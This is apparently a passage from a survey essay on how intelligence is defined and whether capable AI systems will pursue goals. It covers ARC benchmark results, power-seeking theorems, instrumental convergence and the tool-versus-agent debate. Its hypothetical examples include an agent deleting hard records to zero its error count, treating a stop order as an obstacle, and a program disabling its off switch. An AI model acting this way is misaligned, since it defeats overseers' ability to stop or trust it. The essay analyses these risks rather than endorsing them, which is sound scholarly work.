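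Keeping the same aim in every environment would even lower a system's score. One environment may reward climbing and the next may reward staying put, so a system that always climbed would do badly in the second. The exception is an aim that fits every environment, such as getting reward for its own sake. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal this way, as fixed in the narrow sense of maximising reward and flexible in the broad sense. A system with some other aim might also collect reward as a means to that aim, and it would get the same score.

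Some people who define intelligence this way insist that an intelligent system must have a goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended McCarthy's wording in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* and told an interviewer for AIhub that "you have to have a goal". But according to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, he calls a system goal-seeking if we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms, so even a thermostat can sometimes qualify. This is close to Dennett's view.

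Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, distinguished intelligence from autonomy more sharply. They accepted that a chess computer is intelligent by the behavioural standard most AI researchers use, but denied that it is autonomous, because it has only one thing to do and cannot choose among independent goals. Like Luck and d'Inverno, they held that goals set from outside belong to whoever set them.

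### How high scorers are likely to be built

Since nobody could build the giant table, a real system with a high score would have to work out its responses as it went along. Legg and Hutter compared a series of simple designs to show what helps. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. It still fails in a game that rewards the player only for choosing a different action from the previous one, because it keeps no record of its last move, but a longer memory solves that problem.

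Memory is not enough in another of their games, which involves a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns more than five times as much as two turns of resting. A program that looks only one turn ahead will rest, apart from occasional random moves, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb.

AIXI, a theoretical system that Hutter devised, is at the top of the series. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Even AIXI can go wrong if its initial weights are badly chosen, because it may so overestimate the risk of disaster from trying something new that it never tries it and never corrects the error.

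The definition thus gives some reason to expect that very capable general systems will remember, learn and plan. A planner chooses actions for their expected results, so it will be strongly goal-directed while it works on a task. Some researchers argue that building systems this capable also gives them lasting wants, but that is a further claim about how machines develop and does not follow from the definition.

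### Answering, explaining and understanding

Much of what we call intelligence does not look like achieving goals. A person may answer a question, explain why the sky is blue, or understand a proof without doing anything about it. In an earlier note, *Defining intelligence* (1983), McCarthy himself wrote that an intelligent entity is good at understanding its situation, and that successful action may demonstrate this understanding but "isn't identical with it". Being good at deciding what to do came second on his list, and only on the assumption that the entity has goals.

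Defenders of this definition can reply that all these activities become tasks once somebody scores them. An examiner can give one point for a correct answer, or judge an explanation by whether the listener can then solve a new problem. Legg and Hutter argued this way about understanding. They said their measure already includes understanding if it improves performance in some well-defined situation, and they did not see how to define it if it never makes a measurable difference.

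This reply works well for answers and explanations, but less well for someone who understands a proof and keeps quiet. We would normally say that she understood it before anyone tested her. Defenders could say that she had the ability all along, but then it was an ability to succeed if someone set her a task, and she didn't need a goal to have it.

The reply also weakens the link between intelligence and goals. Under it, a translation model achieves the goal of translating well, but only because somebody grades its translations. If that is enough to have a goal, the definition gives us no reason to expect a better translator to start wanting anything.

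## Intelligence defined as learning ability or as many abilities

A chess program plays one game well but cannot learn another by itself. Some researchers conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn, and that success at goals is the wrong thing to measure. Others doubt that there is any one thing to measure, because a mind has many abilities and each can be strong or weak independently of the others. Both views have led to tests, on which AI systems have improved quickly.

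### Chollet's measure of learning

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that we cannot infer this about a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. The program could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

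Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's score:

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

- Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet would give weight to tasks that matter to people.
- Skill is how well the system performs after practice, in situations it has not met before.
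- Difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system must work out for itself, because neither its starting knowledge nor the simplest rule that fits its practice supplies it.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with.
- Experience is the useful new information it receives during practice. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.

Chollet defined the last three using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did for the complexity of environments, so nobody can calculate an exact score under his definition either.

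Suppose four programs end up playing a card game equally well, with value and skill both set to 1. The other figures are invented.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drilled on every position | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner needs more than twice as much experience as the quick one, which halves its score. The last two programs score zero because their developers left them nothing to work out. The giant table of responses that scores so well on the Legg-Hutter measure would also get zero, because it starts with all the answers.

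Chollet distinguished a learning process from the program it produces. In his terms, a procedure for training neural networks may be intelligent, but a finished network that plays one game is only its output. He compared such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof.

Defining intelligence as learning ability fits some uses of the word "intelligent" better than others. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, the engineer Eric Drexler notes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may keep great expertise while learning nothing new, and most people would still call her intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.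 Chollet wanted a definition that would steer research towards flexible systems, and he did not claim that his was the only true one.

The computer scientist Pei Wang also put learning at the centre. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he described intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, must respond in time, and must accept problems its designers did not foresee. On this view, a program that sorts lists by a standard method is not intelligent, however fast it runs, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs. Wang saw coping with shortages of time and computing power as part of the purpose of intelligence, whereas Chollet's formula covers only how well a system uses information, though Chollet suggested that researchers could add time, computation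 or energy.

### The ARC tests

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows, on average, about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One puzzle's rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another's is to move a red object until it touches a blue one. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that he thought people have almost from birth, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

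The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so it loses credit if it finishes a game through long trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

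That gap closed within months. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). On the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the best score in the foundation's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

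The scores depend heavily on what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It is hard to learn a game efficiently while forgetting why you made the last move, so the higher score seems a fair measure of what the model and its software can do together. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but thinks a future system with general intelligence should need only the standard set-up.

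The efficiency results are more surprising, because ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency even after AI could finish the games. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

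In Chollet's formula, however, the number of actions measures only experience within the game. The model also brings what it absorbed from a vast body of text, and nobody knows how large that makes its priors. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. Adults also bring a lifetime of experience, often including video games, so prior experience complicates the comparison for both. The results show that a current language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in very few moves, but they don't measure its intelligence on Chollet's scale. The games are small and entirely predictable, and ARC Prize does not claim that a perfect score amounts to general intelligence.

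### The case against a single scale

Chollet's measure gives each system one number, once someone has chosen the tasks. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly rejected any single ranking of intelligence. He asked how we would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly thought each AI system would also be strong in some ways and weak in others, so "smarter than humans" would be meaningless.

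The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that to give a system an overall score, we must list the kinds of task that matter and decide how much each one counts. Equally reasonable lists and weights can produce very different rankings. They also warn against reading much into a machine's IQ score, because skill at IQ-test puzzles may go with wider abilities in people but need not do so in a language model.

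Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different complaint. He said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us (quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, develops the point with the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is the best chess player in history by human standards but plays much worse than a program on an ordinary computer. Chollet gave a more telling example. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that goes to the farthest point each time.

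Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved as hunter-gatherers and later invented chess and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have unlimited time or memory, and that within their limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

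Both sides seem right about the brain, and they mostly disagree about how broad an ability must be to count as "general." Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. That average includes endless problems with no pattern to find. If any number were equally likely to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, nobody could guess better than anyone else. As Chollet noted, the problems we meet in this universe do have patterns. The theorem rules out a system that is good at every possible problem, but not one that beats people at every task they care about.

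LeCun's complaint doesn't support Kelly's either. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming at generality and build systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at useful tasks. They would measure progress by how fast systems learn, which is again a single quantity.

### Why test scores rise together

The best evidence for a common scale is that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical measure called the general factor, or *g*. In the standard model of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, *g* is at the top, above broad abilities such as visual processing and short-term memory. Below those are more than 80 narrow abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

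AI models show something similar. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model one number for its capability and each test one number for its difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases:

predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

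The function σ produces the S-shape, and the slope is how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

The researchers acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model and say they assumed one for simplicity. The assumption still worked well. On tests with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. One number per model could not have predicted this much if abilities were unrelated. Kelly's claim that there is no common measure is therefore too strong, at least for current models.

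But a common factor in the scores does not show that one faculty produces them. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, and their developers work on mathematics, coding and general knowledge at the same time. The scores would therefore rise together even if each skill depended on separate machinery inside the model. Mathematics problems and coding tasks also both require careful reading, so better reading alone would raise both scores.

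Chollet made the same point about people with an analogy to physical fitness. If we tested a crowd on sprinting, swimming and throwing a basketball, the results would correlate and we could calculate a general factor of fitness. That would not mean that the body has a fitness organ, or that a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar comparison but is more favorable to the idea of general intelligence. Health, hormones and exercise affect all the muscles, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another even though strength has many parts.

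Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than the single number predicted and worse on a test that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second factor, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Companies can evidently improve some abilities more than others. A fairer test for a single faculty would compare models of the same age and training budget, or deliberately improve one ability and see whether unrelated ones also improve.

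### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tried to measure the whole profile of abilities by taking ten from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and making each worth 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI. They left out physical skills such as movement and touch.

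| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could keep what it learned from one session to the next as a person does. These figures are old for this field and are not a reliable guide to current models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used them in November 2026.

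The equal weights drew criticism at once. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories. It earns 9 points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging, which lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

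Even so, the choice of weights doesn't always matter. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Weights decide the ranking only when each side is better at something, as with a squirrel and a horse, or GPT-5 and an adult who knows less mathematics but can remember what happened last week. Kelly is right about those cases. But a system that beat people at every ability on the list would rank above them under any weighting, and "smarter than humans" would then have a clear meaning.

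### Goals in these definitions

Neither account requires a system to have a goal of its own. In Chollet's formula, as in the Legg-Hutter measure, an examiner supplies the scoring rule. Chollet assumed that the learner aims to produce skilled programs and said he did not try to model why. Wang's definition does not mention goals.

The designers of each ARC-AGI-3 game also decide what counts as winning, but they don't tell the model, which must work it out. ARC Prize calls this "goal-setting", although the goal is assigned. Finding an unstated goal takes skill, and a model that can do it needs less instruction. The test does not measure whether the model still pursues the goal after the game ends.

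The list of abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues includes planning, which means devising steps towards a specific goal, but it does not include wanting anything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, notes that their definition omits autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. A system that did everything on the list when asked, but was otherwise idle, could apparently score 100.

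LeCun says that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. He thinks intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. A person can supply the goal for the plan, as in Russell's standard model.

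## The case that capable systems will pursue goals

LeCun expects people to set goals and machines to work out how to achieve them. Many researchers doubt that this division will last. Some argue that finishing long, difficult work takes behaviour that amounts to wanting something. Others argue that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Still others argue that competition will push companies to build systems that act without waiting for people. These arguments are separate, so refuting one would not refute the others.

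### Finishing a long task

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about superintelligence, made the argument about difficult work in chapter 3 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they claim that building AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs want things. They use "want" to describe behaviour, whether or not the system has feelings. A system wants an outcome, or is strongly goal-directed, if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

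The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025), in *Computers Don't Want*, objected that a computer only follows instructions. We often cannot work out what a program will do by reading its code, but he warned against mistaking this complexity for desire. He wrote that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training. This doesn't refute a claim about behaviour, since training could be what makes a system steer. His complaint that the later chapters treat a superintelligence as having preferences and acting in its own interest is stronger, because the behavioural definition alone does not justify that.

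In *The Road to Wanting*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect steering to emerge because flexible pursuit of an outcome overcomes more obstacles than a fixed routine does, which they argue is why evolution kept favouring it. One example is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to check it, and comes back for the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked again. He repeated this forty times. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Similarly, a driver who knows the map can plan new journeys, while one who has memorised a list of turns can make only one.

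Long projects contain many such obstacles. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to move its appointment records to a new computer system within twelve weeks.

- In week 2, the agent finds that many patients appear twice under different spellings. It has to see that copying everything would defeat the purpose, and work out which records match.
- In week 5, the supplier updates the new system and the transfer stops working. The agent needs another way to move the records.
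- In week 8, the only person who can approve access goes on leave, so the agent has to find out who else can do it.
- In week 10, the agent notices that deleting the most difficult records would bring the error count down to zero. To succeed, it must leave them in.
- In week 11, a manager tells it to stop.

Nobody could write a complete plan in advance, because if each week could bring any one of ten surprises, the plan would have to cover a trillion sequences of events. Soares argues that the planner therefore has to stay involved and revise the plan as it goes. It has to keep the same target while its methods change, because a system that took up a new target after every setback would never finish. He concludes that being able to do long tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting, in the behavioural sense. He also fears that such a system would treat the manager in week 11 as another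 obstacle.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system can be good at identifying which action would maximise X without wanting X. It may do just as well when asked about Y. Each morning, the hospital's software could give a model a description of the situation, ask which action would best advance the move, and carry out the answer. The model would not have to store the goal from one day to the next, and the hospital could change the goal by changing the question.

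Soares's supporters can answer that the model and the software together still steer around obstacles. Christiano accepted that people may define wanting this way. But he pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, and here they could control that with a new prompt. He thought the argument relied on one meaning of "want" to show that capable systems want things and another to show that they are dangerous.

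Christiano's reply successfully answers the claim that a system needs its own goals to carry out long tasks. A long project needs a stable target, but text can supply it, as it does in Codex. The manager's order is still a problem, because a model that considers only how to complete the move might correctly answer that the agent should ignore the manager. The hospital would have to ask a better question, or use a model trained to treat an order to stop differently from a broken transfer.

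Soares also thinks that a system trained to achieve X will probably end up pursuing something else that went along with X during training, though he admitted giving even less argument for this claim. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. If the same happened in AI training, the system would end up with aims of its own.

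The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but evolution could not set people's aims for a particular day, whereas developers train a model on many tasks and state each one in the prompt. A model that carried one task's aim into the next would therefore get less reward, as it would on the Legg-Hutter measure. A model whose goal was reward itself would not lose reward this way, and Christiano thought that trained systems might well end up with that goal.

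### Means that serve almost any goal

The argument about useful means goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviors would follow from its pursuit of a goal, even though nobody had programmed them. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

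Bostrom calls his version instrumental convergence and lists five means that would help with many final goals: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct. Claude did nothing like what Minsky imagined. This doesn't refute Minsky, whose machine had no goal except the proof, but it shows that a system can do the task without being like his machine.

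Suppose a chess program has a 70% chance of winning if it plays on, but half the time its operator switches it off, which counts as a loss. Its overall chance of winning is then 35%. An ordinary program cannot act on this because it chooses only among chess moves. If a programmer added "disable the switch" to its list of moves, the program would calculate that this move raises its chance of winning to 70%, and would choose it without any fear of death. The programmer could penalize that move, but outside a game it is hard to list every action that would amount to disabling the switch.

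The argument is therefore that a system has a reason to prevent itself from being switched off if it acts on a final goal, if being switched off would make success less likely, and if it can find an easy enough way to prevent it. A translation model doesn't meet the first condition, and the chess programs people actually use have so far not met the third.

Even when the conditions hold, a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to gather resources first.

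### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most possible rewards.

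Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it can reach any of three rooms and stay there. Only its long-run average reward counts, so it should go wherever the reward is highest. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters. With 999 rooms, the share would be 99.9%.

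The main theorem generalises this count. It applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger, and when neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. For any initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off is usually a single outcome from which nothing else is reachable, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. In the video game *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost ends the game, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most rewards therefore make escaping optimal, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

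Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states averages 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three averages 3/4. Power in this sense means having options. The researchers had not established when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

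Seeking power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In one of their examples, one road leads to three destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power, but the second is the better choice two thirds of the time.

The theorem concerns optimal policies in worlds the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. They required only that changing a setting can redirect the system from one outcome to another. One example is a rule that picks A if the setting is 1 and B if it is 2 to 6. The rule does no planning, but it picks B for five of the six settings. A rule that always picks A would not meet their requirement. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies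 the same reasoning to policies a system might learn in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Both results count possible goals and give every rearrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers do not choose rewards at random. If they want the robot to switch off, they can give the off state the highest reward, and the optimal policy will be to go left. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, though they suspected that it may be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorem does show that the worry does not come entirely from treating machines like people, because the tendency follows from the structure of the environment.

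### What random desires would favour

Gallow tested Bostrom's version with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumed we know nothing about what she wants. He represented her desires by giving a random number to every way the world could turn out, and asked which choices would be rational given those desires.

An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two. Sia, for example, is as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on, since the world goes on after she shuts down and she may like what happens in it. But Gallow did find three biases.

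Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose she has three options, one with a certain result and two that could each lead to any of a great many results. If the value she places on each result is random, the average value of each uncertain option will usually be close to the middle, while the value of the certain result will often be far above or below it. The certain option will therefore be the best of the three about half the time, instead of a third. Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that give her more choices later.

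Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, better thinking or better technology. He did find a bias towards keeping later choices open, which resembles the finding of Turner and colleagues. Staying switched on will often keep choices open, so he allows that this bias may overlap with a bias towards survival in particular decisions, but he denies that they are the same. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

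Even the bias towards keeping the same desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can be fully rational about means without preserving its goals.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers Gallow by starting from a particular goal instead of a random one. If a goal takes a month of operation to achieve, a shutdown in the second week makes success less likely, whatever other goals the agent might have had. This is correct, and the case is more relevant because nobody plans to give a machine random goals. However, Clark concedes that the argument establishes only an incentive to avoid shutdown, which other considerations may outweigh. The easiest way to avoid being switched off may be to do the job well. He also limits the argument to agents that regard their goal as settled. As Russell proposed,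 an agent that is unsure of its goal can learn something from a person's decision to stop it, and so may have reason to allow the shutdown.

Gallow also asked why Sia should have desires at all, given that most technology works without them. He thought the question was fair, but assumed for the sake of argument that Sia has desires.

### Competition between tools and agents

The writer Gwern Branwen offered a reason to expect capable systems to pursue goals in practice, even if intelligence does not require them to. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) answers a proposal to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had used Google Maps to explain how a tool differs from an agent. Both work out the best route, but the tool only displays it, while the agent takes it. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be extremely useful and much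 safer than an agent.

Gwern's economic objection is that people want a system to do a job for them, not just tell them how to do it. A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast the work can go. If the person accounts for half the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. If the person takes a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times. The faster the machine gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People may also stop adding much to the work. In chess matches where humans and computers played as teams, humans at first improved the computers' play, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

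Gwern's other objection is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A system that studies random movements of a robot arm may never see it grip anything, whereas one that controls the arm can try its best idea, see what happens and improve on it. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games but became superhuman by playing against itself. He added that an agent can always do a tool's job by choosing not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well.

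The economic prediction has held up well. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025. In January of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" within the year. In July, two OpenAI researchers reported using the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. By 2026, coding agents such as Codex were editing files and running tests by themselves, and Waymo's cars were driving passengers to their destinations. Specialised tools such as translation models and route planners are still useful, however, and Eric Drexler has argued that specialised tools will win out economically.

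The record on learning is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns. Gwern himself was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only this way. But reinforcement learning has since added a great deal, and agents now help with AI research. Older software for tuning a neural network searched through settings that a person had listed, whereas a coding agent can rewrite the program, run a series of experiments and use each result to decide what to try next.

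All of this concerns goals that people assign. Passengers pay a taxi to take them where they want to go, and a taxi that chose its own destination would be worth little to them. Competition therefore rewards agents that are both persistent and obedient. Gwern's argument explains why companies build systems that act, but it gives no reason to think that customers want systems that choose their own goals.

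Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers may not be able to get the persistence without the rest. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they argue that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". When some models were lazy, companies retrained them to push harder, and a task such as finding a medical cure will demand still more initiative. They also doubt that companies can control training well enough to produce initiative that serves only the user. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that an instruction can have unintended effects, but a change in how a chatbot talks is not evidence that it pursues an aim across tasks.

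The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes their concern seriously but is less worried than they are, especially about systems of intermediate ability. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that developers don't need to build AIs that pursue distant outcomes so single-mindedly that every detail of the goal has to be right. An agent could work hard on the hospital's records for twelve weeks without caring what happens to them afterwards. Customers would soon abandon an agent that kept leaving the records to work on its own project, so competition should remove aims that interfere with the job. Competition would do much less to remove an aim that didn't affect the agent's work until the agent could act on it.

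## The case that intelligence can be built without goals

People proposed very capable AI with no goals of its own before today's language models existed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky described a "tool AI" that would show its user the best action, along with its likely effects and the main alternatives, and leave the user to act. Gwern later argued against the idea.

Eric Drexler described a broader alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He treated intelligence as a set of services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, each of which delivers a particular result with limited time and resources. If developers automated more and more services, including the service of developing new ones, the collection could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, without any system in it needing a goal beyond its current job.

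### What training selects

Drexler argues that we should expect AI to lack drives of its own unless something puts them there. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised substantially in January 2026, he suggests that people expect an intelligent machine to protect itself and resist control because every other intelligent thing they know of is a product of evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that dies before it reproduces passes nothing on, so animals' abilities all developed to serve survival and reproduction.

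Training adjusts a machine learning model's weights to reduce its errors on tasks, and researchers keep the network designs, training methods and data that produce useful systems. Unlike natural selection, neither process rewards survival. Even a half-trained model that does everything badly is useful, because the next adjustment starts from its weights, whereas an animal that fails to reproduce passes on no genes. Developers can also copy a good idea from an unrelated system, while bats had to evolve wings independently of birds.

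AI can therefore do without several things that animals need. An animal must act to stay alive, but a model can be stored unused for a year and then answer a question as well as before. Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He thinks this is true even of reinforcement learning, because training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

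Language models complicate the argument because they learn from text by people, who want to go on living and sometimes seek money or power. Drexler accepts that models learn these patterns and act on them in some contexts. A model asked to play a ship's computer facing shutdown might plead not to be turned off, then help the same user with a tax form. He expects developers to find such habits easier to change than a drive that the rest of the system is organised around.

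This is a good reason not to expect AI to inherit an animal's drives, but a system could still come to behave similarly for other reasons. A chess program that can disable its off switch will do so to win, even though nobody selected it for survival. Drexler agrees that instrumental convergence applies to systems that act on final goals, and complains that people often leave out this condition. He also lists ways developers could create such systems, including reinforcement learning with extended interaction and designs that maintain a persistent goal. His claim is about what happens by default, which may change as developers train models on longer tasks.

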